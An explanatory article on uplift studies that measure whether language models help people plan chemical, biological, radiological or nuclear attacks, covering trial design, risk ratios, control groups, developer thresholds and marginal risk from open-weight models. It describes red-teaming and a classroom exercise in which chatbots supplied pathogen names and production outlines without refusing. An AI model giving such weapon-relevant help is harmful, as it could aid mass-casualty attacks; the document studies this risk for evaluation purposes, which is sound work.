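# Measuring whether language models help people carry out hazardous technical tasks

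## What uplift means and how it differs from what a model knows

An uplift study is an experiment that measures whether people do better at a hazardous technical task when they can use a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The tasks usually bear on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biological weapons include toxins made by living organisms as well as the organisms themselves, and radiological weapons expose people to ionising radiation without a nuclear explosion. Universities and research institutes run uplift studies, as do AI developers, partly because the developers' own safety policies set danger thresholds that affect whether a model can be released.

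Uplift is how much access to a model improves what a person can do, compared with a stated alternative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift against public tools alone, which in that study meant the internet and a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts only what a model adds to conventional tools. If someone gets no further in an hour with a model than they would have with a search engine, there is no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

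The word "uplift" is used in more than one sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participant involved. The word also implies a benefit, although the measured effect can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that people do no better with AI.

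### The classroom exercise of 2023

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trace the question to a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described the class in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* People without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences sat out. Each group shared one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices. At the end, each group reported what it had found, and the paper is based on those reports.

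The students got the names of some candidate pathogens, an outline of how laboratories produce such agents, pointers to the published literature, and advice on materials and outside help. The chatbots gave most of this without refusing, but they left out a serious obstacle to one of the routes, an omission that a student without the background could hardly have noticed. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

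The exercise did not measure uplift, because no comparable students spent the same hour with search engines alone. Gupta and colleagues name this as its shortcoming, and Soice and colleagues described it as qualitative, without replicate prompts or detailed records. It therefore gives no evidence of what the students would have done without a chatbot, and people can only guess. The chatbots pointed to papers that were already in print and that an expert would have picked, which a sceptic can take as a sign that they added nothing. Someone more worried can answer that a non-scientist would never have found and connected those papers in an hour. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risk earlier, so part of what they achieved may be due more to the lectures than to the chatbots.

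### The outcome that nobody can observe

Suppose a student either completes a task in the time allowed or fails. Her result with the model is *Y*(1), and the counterfactual, what she would have achieved without it, is *Y*(0). Each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Her own uplift is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Having her try first without the model and then with it doesn't solve this, because she brings to the second attempt whatever she learned in the first. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* gives the standard name for this difficulty, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

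*Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on epidemiological methods, explains that people fall into four groups when the only outcomes are success and failure. Suppose that in a group of 100 novices, 8 would succeed with or without the model, 78 would fail either way, and 12 would succeed only with it. The other 2 would succeed only without it, perhaps because a wrong answer from the model would mislead them. If everyone had the model, 20 would succeed, and if nobody had it, 10 would. The uplift is therefore 10 in 100, which is the 12 people the model helps minus the 2 it hinders. An experiment can estimate the two totals, 20 and 10, but it can't identify the 12, because anyone who succeeds with the model might be one of the 8 who would have succeeded without it.

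Uplift studies randomly assign participants to two groups. The model group works with the model under test and usually the internet as well, while the control group works without that model. Because assignment does not depend on talent or motivation, both groups have the same mix of participants on average. The control group's success rate therefore estimates the rate the model group would have reached without the model. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the difference between the groups would combine the effect of their motivation with the model's effect.

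The substitution works only on average. In groups of ten, one gifted participant changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The substitution also fails if members of the control group secretly use a chatbot, because their results no longer show what people achieve without one.

Random assignment measures the effect of giving people access to a model, even though some of them may barely use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore separates the effect of assignment from the effect among participants who actually used the system, and recommends reporting both. A determined attacker would presumably use whatever was available, so a trial of a hazardous task in which many participants ignore a helpful model will tend to understate the risk.

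### Difference and ratio

Write *p*<sub>M</sub> for the success rate in the model group and *p*<sub>C</sub> for the rate in the control group. There are two usual ways to state the size of the uplift:

difference = *p*<sub>M</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub>

risk ratio = *p*<sub>M</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>C</sub>

Three invented cases show why a reader needs both.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Risk ratio | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
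|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2.0 | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1,000 |

The success rate doubles in both of the first two rows, but a thousand people must have the model for one more to succeed in the first row, compared with ten in the second. Reporting only the difference also leaves out useful information. The last two rows both show a rise of ten percentage points, but in the second row the model doubled the number of people who could do the task, though most still could not, while in the third row half could do it without the model.

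Medical researchers met this problem long ago. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT standard for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both figures because ratios tend to vary less across populations with different starting rates, and so carry over better from one setting to another, but a ratio alone makes it easy to overstate the effect when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8 to 20 percent of trials followed this advice.

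Success is usually rare in weapons tasks, but a small difference between the success rates with and without a model can still matter. The expected number of extra successes is that difference multiplied by the number of people who try. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point means ten more successes if 10,000 people try, and almost certainly none if five do. An uplift study can estimate the difference but not how many people would try, so that figure has to come from another source.

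Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no unit and so can be compared between tasks. This is reasonable for success rates but less so for marks on a scale, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. If a plan's mark rises from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio is 2. If the same scale is numbered from 1 to 11, the mark rises from 3 to 5 and the ratio is about 1.7.

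The ratio also fails when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the formula then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible. That follows if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a small control group can have no successes even when the true rate is higher. If one novice in ten could succeed unaided, a control group of twenty would still contain no successes about 12 percent of the time.

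### Three claims that need different evidence

Public arguments about dangerous models often conflate claims that need quite different evidence. The easiest claim to establish is that a model can state hazardous information. Testers do this by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful answers from a model, and one such answer is enough. The classroom exercise supports this kind of claim. This evidence leaves open whether the answer is correct, whether the reader could tell, whether a search would have found the same thing, and whether anyone could act on it. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely compare the results with what people can do using ordinary tools.

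A stronger claim is that a model outscores experts on a test. Chan and colleagues report, for example, that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas. Because the examiners know the right answers, a high score shows that the model's information is good. But the examiners also write the questions, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention and may not recognise the right answer.

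A lack of knowledge may not be what holds people back. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that higher scores on knowledge tests may be a poor guide to risk while materials, hands-on skill or laboratory capacity remain scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 in 100 people could find out unaided what a task requires, and that one in 100 of those who know could carry it out. The success rate is then 0.8 percent. A model that taught everyone what to do would raise it only to 1 percent. A model that instead helped people through practical failures, so that five in 100 of those who know could finish, would raise it to 4 percent. NTI considers evidence that a system can troubleshoot failures or use scientific tools potentially more informative than test scores, provided that the system lets someone complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

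A low score on an expert test also does not prove that a model is safe. A model that scores well below specialists may still have far more knowledge than a beginner, who might gain a good deal from using it.

Only a comparison between people can support the remaining claim, that a person achieves more with the model than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone on the same task, which shows how much its performance differs from that of people using it. Suppose novices with the internet succeed 10 percent of the time, novices with the model 35 percent, and the model by itself 60 percent. The uplift is 25 points, or a ratio of 3.5. The 25 points between 35 and 60 are ability that the model has but the novices failed to draw out, a loss that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

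Real results also show a difference between expert-level instruction and uplift. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists judged between 19 and 69 percent of the model-assisted work, depending on the class of weapon, to be at least as good as expert instruction. All four classes passed the study's bar for expert-level instruction, but only the radiological class met its criteria for material uplift, which required plans written with the model to improve enough on plans written without it.

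Even a sound finding of uplift applies only to the task that participants performed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems solved at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate, according to Chan and colleagues, who also describe a trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve completion of laboratory tasks. These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Uplift also does not mean that the work would succeed, since a scoring panel can correctly record an improvement in a plan that would still fail.

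### The choices that every study must make

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes checking a finished claim by stating it in one sentence that gives the population and task, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the period of the study. If someone cannot fill in one of these, the claim probably goes further than the evidence. Researchers decide most of them before the study begins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk, which is why researchers should settle the research question first.

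1. Which question the study answers: what threat it concerns, whose ability is at issue, and how large an effect would change a decision.
2. What the control group may use: the internet alone, an older model, or models that anyone can already download.
3. Who takes part: novices, students with some training, or experts, with the limits of each category stated.
4. What access the model group has: which version of the model, with or without its refusals, and with how much practice in using it.
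5. What counts as doing better: marks on a written test, specialists' scores for a plan, or results at a laboratory bench.
6. How the researchers will analyse the results: how many participants they need, how they will report the difference and the ratio, and what a finding of no effect would rule out.
7. What decision follows from each possible result, and who takes it.

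## Setting the question and the threshold before the study

Before recruiting participants, researchers have to make the question "Does this model help people make weapons?" specific enough for an experiment to answer. They have to decide what kind of attacker to consider, which parts of an attack to study, how much harm the attack would have to do, and how large an improvement would count as too much. The same model can pass or fail depending on these choices.

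### The attacker, the stages and the harm

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, assumed an attacker with a little scientific training. They excluded people with none, arguing that they could not act on a model's instructions. They also excluded people with a lot of training, arguing that a model would not newly enable them because they could already plan an attack without one. This makes sense if the question is about novices. But a well-funded team of scientists may be stuck on one hard problem, and a study of beginners can't show whether a model would solve it for them. Gupta and colleagues also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This is less convincing, because random assignment would spread experts across both groups.

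The attacker's resources also matter. Three of the four scenarios by Gupta and colleagues have a lone attacker with $7,500, while the nuclear scenario has a smuggler with $75,000. A bigger budget could make a model's help less important, because the attacker can pay for expertise, or more important, because a lack of equipment no longer stops the plan.

A threat chain is the sequence of stages that an attacker would have to complete. For chemical and biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues listed the choice of weapon type, agent and target, followed by acquiring resources, production, weaponisation, deployment, and finally protecting oneself and getting past defences. They chose the weapon type, agent and target themselves and asked participants to plan the rest, so their results don't measure any help a model might give with those choices. Their nuclear chain consisted of acquiring material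 and moving it across a border, so a finding of no uplift there applies to smuggling and leaves open whether the model would help anyone design a weapon.

Covering only part of the chain can also hide a large effect. The chance of completing an attack is the chance of getting through the first stage, multiplied by the chance of getting through each later stage once the earlier ones have succeeded:

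*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose a task has five stages, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 40 to 48 percent. A study of any single stage would find a rise of eight percentage points, but the chance of completing all five would rise from about 1.0 percent to about 2.5 percent, a risk ratio of about 2.5. A rule that requires a rise of ten points would miss this effect both at every stage and for the whole chain, whereas a rule that requires a risk ratio of 2 for the whole chain would detect it. Multiplying the stage figures is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, and Gupta and colleagues told their specialists to score each stage on that assumption.

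The scale of harm chosen as the threshold determines which plans count as successes. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios in that study aimed at 100 or more casualties. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plan that specialists judge adequate for the lower threshold may be inadequate for the higher one, so raising the threshold lowers the success rate in both groups and makes a difference between them harder to detect. It can also exclude whole classes of weapon. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues consulted, none of the 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent caused 100 casualties.

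### How developers word their thresholds

The threshold for too much help usually comes from a developer's safety policy, which describes the abilities that call for stronger protections. The table lists the chemical and biological thresholds in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline | Wording that carries the judgement | Number for the amount of help |
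|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | None named | "significantly help" | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | None |
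| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" assistance | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself working through laboratory tools | None named in the threshold | "enable" an expert, or complete the work "without human intervention" | None |

The two descriptions of a beginner are similar but would lead to different recruitment. An engineering graduate fits Anthropic's description but might not fit OpenAI's, which requires a relevant background. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field under test, so a biology graduate, who fits Anthropic's description, could not have joined their biological group. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold. No uplift study can test the automated half of OpenAI's Critical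 threshold, because it involves no human for the model to help.

The baselines differ more sharply. OpenAI's is 2021, before the public had ChatGPT, so a new model can cross the threshold by giving help that older chatbots already give. Anthropic similarly uses a 2023 baseline for novel weapons. It names no baseline for known weapons, so the study's designers have to decide what "significantly" is measured against.

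None of the four thresholds has a number for how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat, or all of them. If a model enabled every novice, a trial with a dozen participants would probably show it, but if it enabled only 0.01 percent, the trial would need about 30,000 people in the model group for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success.

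The policies also differ in which weapons they cover. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats in a research category, which has no High or Critical level. In its combined biological and chemical category, it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. However, Gupta and colleagues concluded that researchers must test each class of weapon separately, and their one positive finding, for radiological weapons, falls outside the thresholds in the table.

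Gupta and colleagues compared the wording of Amazon's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks with criteria of their own. Amazon describes the attacker as a "non-subject matter expert", uses publicly available research and tools as the baseline, and requires the uplift to be "material". It covers all four classes of weapon, and it is the only one of the five developers whose CBRN threshold requires that the person could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Google DeepMind, for which they used a 2024 source, also covers all four classes and compares uplift with a baseline, but it describes the attacker partly by resources ("medium resourced"). Meta refers to a "level of uplift" over textbooks, the internet and existing AI.

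Including existing AI in the baseline could reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 percent with chatbots already on the market, and 22 percent with a new model. The new model more than quadruples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but adds two percentage points compared with existing chatbots. Neither comparison shows whether the help is "material" or "meaningful". Gupta and colleagues had to choose their own figure for "material" before they could apply the term.

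OpenAI's wording may soon change, because the company announced in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It was still rating models as High or Critical in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, also covers CBRN risks, but OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document in May.

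### Fixing the rule before the data

Because the policies don't specify the amount, the people running a study have to set it. A decision rule sets in advance which results lead to which verdict. Pre-registration means filing a dated plan with a registry or another outside party before collecting data. The plan covers the outcomes, the number of participants, the analysis and the decision rule.

Suppose a trial without such a plan finds that 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet and 18 percent with the model, a difference of 8 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.8. Someone who wants to release the model could propose that only a rise of 10 points is material, which the model would pass, while someone who wants to hold it back could propose a risk ratio of 1.5, which it would fail. A reasonable person might have picked either threshold beforehand. Whatever the result, someone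 could choose a threshold just above or below it. This matters especially when the company that will sell the model also runs the study, but a researcher hoping for an alarming paper has the same freedom.

Choosing the outcome after seeing the data can distort the result just as much. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant even if the model has no effect. They could then report only that one. They could also hide a real effect on one stage by averaging it with stages where the model didn't help, redefine success, drop participants who seemed not to be trying, or stop recruiting once the results suited them. Researchers often do these things in good faith, because each decision looks sensible once the data are in.

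A registered plan still allows researchers to explore the data afterwards, provided they label that work as exploratory. If they have to depart from the plan, for example because the developer withdraws the model halfway through, readers can see what changed and when. Gupta and colleagues recommend defining measurable criteria before collecting data, to prevent rationalisation afterwards, and they describe their own criteria as prespecified. Outsiders can check such a claim only if someone other than the researchers holds a dated copy of the criteria. Of the eleven studies they compare, Gupta and colleagues describe only the laboratory trial with 153 participants as pre-registered.

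A full plan for a weapons study may contain scenarios that are too dangerous to publish. Researchers can instead give the plan to a trusted outside body, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan.

A useful rule also covers unclear results. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, and the trial finds a rise of 8 with an uncertainty range of −2 to 18. The model would pass under a rule that requires proof of danger to fail it, but not under one that requires proof of safety to pass it, because a rise of 18 points is compatible with the data. Anthropic moved towards the stricter position in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds.

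Where to put the burden of proof depends partly on the consequences of a false alarm. When a model reaches Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds, the company commits to keeping at least its existing protections, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as including classifiers, access controls and security measures. For a developer that already has these in place, wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous causes fairly little disruption, so a low bar for that conclusion makes sense. If a model crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm there would be far more disruptive.

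### The case against a fixed number

The best argument against setting tests in advance also comes from Anthropic's 2024 change. Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations because such tests can miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Its most accurate tests were also changing so often that getting the board's approval beforehand had become impractical. In the same revision, it removed several numbers from its testing method, including the 1 percent of a model's computing budget that testers were to use to draw out its abilities.

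Other developers have had similar trouble. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate their threshold values as models improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI thinks its framework, which mostly dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. However, OpenAI is rewriting the framework because of cybersecurity, not weapons.

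Numerical thresholds can also look more objective than they are. To judge whether plans written with the model were reliable enough to be dangerous, Gupta and colleagues based their thresholds on the record of past plots. Attackers had used an agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, so the threshold for delivering a chemical weapon was 55 percent. For radiological weapons it was 7 percent, because attackers had used an agent in 3 of 42 plots, and one more success among those 42 would have raised it to nearly 10 percent. A plan with a 20 percent chance of delivery would be well above the radiological threshold and far below the chemical one. Oddly, the more often attackers have succeeded with a class of weapon, the more reliable a plan must be to count as dangerous. The method also doesn't compare these plans with plans written without the model, so it cannot by itself show uplift.

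But without a number, someone still has to make an arbitrary judgement about whether a rise from 10 to 18 percent is "significant", and they make it after seeing the result. Anthropic concedes that under its flexible approach, one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic does use a figure in its threshold for automated AI research, which refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's equivalent refers to making the same progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic has revised its threshold more than once and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

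Much of the disagreement disappears if the policy and the study serve different purposes. A policy has to apply to several generations of models, so a phrase such as "significantly help" may be as precise as it can be. A study tests a particular model over a few weeks, so a number chosen at the start is unlikely to go out of date before the end. For instance, the researchers could write in the protocol that the developer will treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless the data rule out a doubling of the success rate compared with internet access alone, and that this figure applies only to this trial. The next team can choose a different figure and explain why, as long as it does so before its participants begin.

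## Choosing the comparison: internet access, older models and open models

A threshold such as a doubling of the success rate means nothing until researchers decide what the control group may use. Five comparisons cover most of the options.

| What the control group may use | Question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | Does the model help at all? | Real attackers have at least a search engine |
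| The web without language models | What do language models add to older tools? | Few people still work this way |
| The web as it is now, with AI summaries and free chatbots | What does this model add to what people already do? | Participants use different tools, and the tools keep changing |
| The developer's previous model | What did the latest round of development add? | The previous model may already have been dangerous |
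| The best open-weight model | What would a release add to what anyone can download? | The open model may already be dangerous |

A control group without any tools is mainly useful for checking the task. If people working from memory often succeed, the task is too easy to show what the web or a model adds.

The web without language models became the usual control early on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The first was a classroom exercise, and the next three, by OpenAI, Anthropic and the policy research institute RAND, all used internet access as the comparison. This control suits a policy that measures against a fixed past year, as OpenAI's framework does with 2021. Today's web with language models blocked is fairly close to what people had then.

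Researchers could instead let control participants work as they normally would. They would not have to enforce a ban on chatbots, and the result would apply to how people behave now. But one participant might use a free chatbot nearly as good as the model under test while another used none, and the control group's average would depend on how many of each the study recruited. The result would also go out of date quickly as free chatbots improve.

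When both groups use a model, researchers can hide which model each participant has. They can't do this when one group has a chatbot and the other has a search engine, so participants may try harder or give up sooner because they know which tool they were given.

The model group should have every tool the control group has, plus the model. Otherwise the difference between the groups combines the effect of gaining a model with the effect of losing another tool. An additional group with the model but no web access can show how much people achieve with the model alone. Peppin and colleagues point out that RAND had no such group. However, an attacker would have both the model and the web, so this group can only supplement the main comparison.

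### How Active Site kept its control group off language models

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned in earlier sections. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team kept the 76 people in the control group from using language models while leaving them most of the web.

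Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using laptops and phones that the study supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every language-model tool that the team knew of, including chatbot websites and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Without the block, a control participant using a search engine could have unintentionally received a language model's answer.

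The control group could use search engines, image search, scientific databases, online courses, textbooks, suppliers' websites and YouTube. They could read discussion forums and social media but could not post, comment or vote. The team blocked chatrooms, messaging apps and email because an expert could have used them to solve a participant's problem in real time. The model group had the same rules but could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team blocked other companies' models for this group too, so that everyone in it had help of similar quality.

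The wide range of permitted sites matters as much as the blocks. At the end of the trial, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. If the team had limited everyone to text, the control group would have lost the resource it found most helpful, and the models would probably have looked more useful than they are to someone with ordinary internet access.

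The team told participants not to study the tasks at home and told the control group not to use language models for help. Outside the laboratory, it had to trust them to comply. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted using AI tools, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The main analysis kept these four in the control group, and a second analysis without them led to the same conclusions. Keeping them in the main analysis was the right choice, because people who break the rules may be the most determined participants or the most stuck, and removing them would make the two groups less alike.

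Four is probably a minimum, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule. The temptation to break it also seems to have grown, because control participants became more convinced over the eight weeks that a language model would have helped them. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment, so the course didn't create a difference between the groups, but it also taught the control group to use tools they were then not allowed to use.

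Participants knew which group they were in, so disappointed control participants could have stopped coming. But attendance was nearly the same in both groups, with 64 of 76 control participants and 64 of 77 participants in the model group attending at least 35 sessions.

### Which way the errors push

Secret use of a model by the control group, often called contamination or leakage, makes the uplift look smaller than it is. If a share *c* of the control group uses the model and gains as much from it as the model group does, then on average:

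observed difference = (1 − *c*) × true difference

Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the web and 30 percent with the model, a true difference of 20 points. If 4 in 76 control participants use the model throughout, the observed difference falls to about 19 points. If a quarter do, it falls to 15 points and the risk ratio drops from 3 to 2. The difference would shrink to 5 points only if three-quarters of the control group used the model. Researchers can therefore use the formula to check quickly whether leakage could explain a disappointing result. Even if three times as many people in Active Site's control group had used a model as admitted it, and had used it constantly, a true difference of 20 points would still have appeared as about 17. Leakage on that scale can't account for the trial's finding of no significant difference in completing the main sequence of tasks.

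Web pages that people have written with language models are harder to exclude. A firewall can block a chatbot but not a tutorial that someone generated with one and posted on an ordinary website. If these pages are accurate, the control group gets some of a model's help indirectly, and the study understates what language models add to the older web. Pages full of errors have the opposite effect, because they mislead the control group. Researchers could limit searches to pages from before late 2022, but this would also remove human-written pages published since. The limit suits a study of what language models add to the older web, but not a study of what a new model adds to today's web, which includes AI-written pages.

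Blocking chatbots can also handicap people who are used to them. Someone who has relied on chatbots since school may be worse at searching than a similar person was in 2021. A control group of such people would do worse than the 2021 baseline it represents, so the trial would overestimate uplift. Researchers can reduce this problem by having all participants practice searching before the trial, just as Active Site had all its participants practice with language models.

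The effect of the ban on human help is less certain. Active Site wanted to simulate a novice who learns without outside assistance, and a secretive attacker might avoid asking anyone. But others would ask a friend, hire a consultant or post an innocent-looking question on a forum. If a helpful human and a model solve the same problems, the ban hurts the control group more and inflates the uplift. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the web alone and 15 percent with the model, and that a knowledgeable friend raises these figures to 12 and 16 percent. The risk ratio is 3 with the ban and about 1.3 without it. The ban would instead understate the uplift if the model helped people find the right expert or understand the expert's answer, because the trial would miss that benefit.

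A time limit can make faster work look like a new ability. If everyone needs eight hours to solve a problem with the web and four with a model, only the model group will succeed in a five-hour trial, but everyone in both groups will succeed in a ten-hour trial. An attacker with months to spare is more like the participants in the longer trial. In Active Site's trial, the model group succeeded at one task about six days sooner, and part of that lead might have appeared as a difference in ability if the trial had been shorter. A limit can also be so short that almost nobody in either group finishes, which hides any help the model gives in the later stages. If researchers record when each participant succeeds, as well as whether they do, readers can see how much the result depends on the time limit.

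### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Peppin and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase in risk from an AI system relative to the tools people already have. In 2024, they took those tools to be essentially the internet. People can now also download capable models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The models scored between 48 and 61 percent on a test where 31 percent is enough to beat the median specialist. A 2026 study using the same definition may therefore need a different control group from a 2024 study.

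Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed with the web alone, 15 percent with the web and an existing open model, and 18 percent with the web and a new model. The new model raises success by 13 percentage points over the web alone, a risk ratio of 3.6, and by 3 points over the open model, a ratio of 1.2. The two ratios are consistent because the open model already triples the success rate, and 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. A developer could truthfully publish either ratio and leave out the other.

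The smaller effect is also much harder to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 18 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 90 people in each group. To detect the difference between 15 and 18 percent, it needs about 2,400 in each group. A trial of affordable size will therefore usually find no significant difference between two similar models, even if there is a real one.

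The argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a developer can change. If 1,000 people attempted the task in the invented example, 150 would succeed with the open model and 180 with the new one. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent 30 successes, rather than the 130 suggested by a comparison with the web, because the open model is already on computers worldwide and can't be recalled. It would also deprive everyone who wanted the new model for legitimate work. Holding the developer responsible for all 130 would make it answerable for the effects of its competitors' earlier releases.

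Companies that release open models have adopted this reasoning. Reflection AI requires that a release add no risk beyond what is already in circulation, and it rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Thinking Machines judged its Inkling models by whether they would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what was already possible with open models. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, outside testers found no capabilities that would increase risk in this way.

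The argument assumes that attackers without the new model would use the older open model. Some might never have heard of it or might be unable to run it. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, although companies that host open models can run it for them. If only half of the attackers in the example would find and use the open model, the realistic baseline is 10 percent, halfway between 5 percent without it and 15 percent with it, and the risk ratio is 1.8 instead of 1.2. A trial that gives the open model to every control participant therefore tends to understate how much risk the new model's release would add.

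A more serious objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one that no single study detects. Under a rule that lets developers release any model whose risk ratio against the best open model is below 1.25, each new open model could multiply the success rate by 1.2 and then become the baseline for the next.

| Releases so far | Success rate | Risk ratio against the previous model | Risk ratio against the web |
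|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (web only) | 5% | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 17.9% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 31.0% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Every model passes, but after ten releases about six times as many novices succeed. Better measurement would not prevent this, because each developer correctly measured the increase from its own model and followed the rule.

A defender of marginal risk can accept this and reply that no single developer can prevent it. Blocking the seventh release would leave the success rate at 14.9 percent, not 5. That reply holds only if the other releases would happen anyway. Each release gives the next developer a higher baseline to compare against, and the series might have stopped early if every developer had used a fixed one. The marginal argument therefore works better for one company deciding alone than for a regulator or industry body that can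 set a rule for everyone.

A trial can include three groups: one with the web alone, one with the web and the best open model, and one with the web and the new model. This measures how much the new model improves performance over the open model and over the web alone. Detecting a large increase over the web takes far fewer people than detecting a small increase over the open model, so the web-only group adds relatively few participants. The decision rule could then set a separate limit for each increase.

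Once one model has crossed a limit set against a fixed baseline such as the web, nearly every later model will cross it too. The limit then can't distinguish a model slightly more dangerous than its predecessor from one that is far more dangerous. To tell them apart, the developer needs the marginal comparison with existing models. Anyone deciding how much to spend on defences outside the models, such as checks on people who order hazardous materials, still needs the total measured against the web.

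The timing of developers' releases also affects the baseline. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight releases, argues that open models catch up with closed ones within a few months. On this view, if a company holds back an ability that its closed model already has, other developers will probably make it available soon. That could be a reason not to hold it back, or a reason to use those months to prepare defences. *Beyond the Binary* proposes basing decisions about open release on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk rather than ideology or precedent. A finding that a new model is no worse than one already released is close to an argument from precedent. It shows that someone accepted a similar risk before, which is reassuring only if they had good evidence that the earlier model was safe.

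### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI applied the marginal approach in a small trial, which it published in November 2026 alongside Beam, its first open-weight model. The company compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, and used the result as one of several pieces of evidence for rating Beam's biological risk as Limited.

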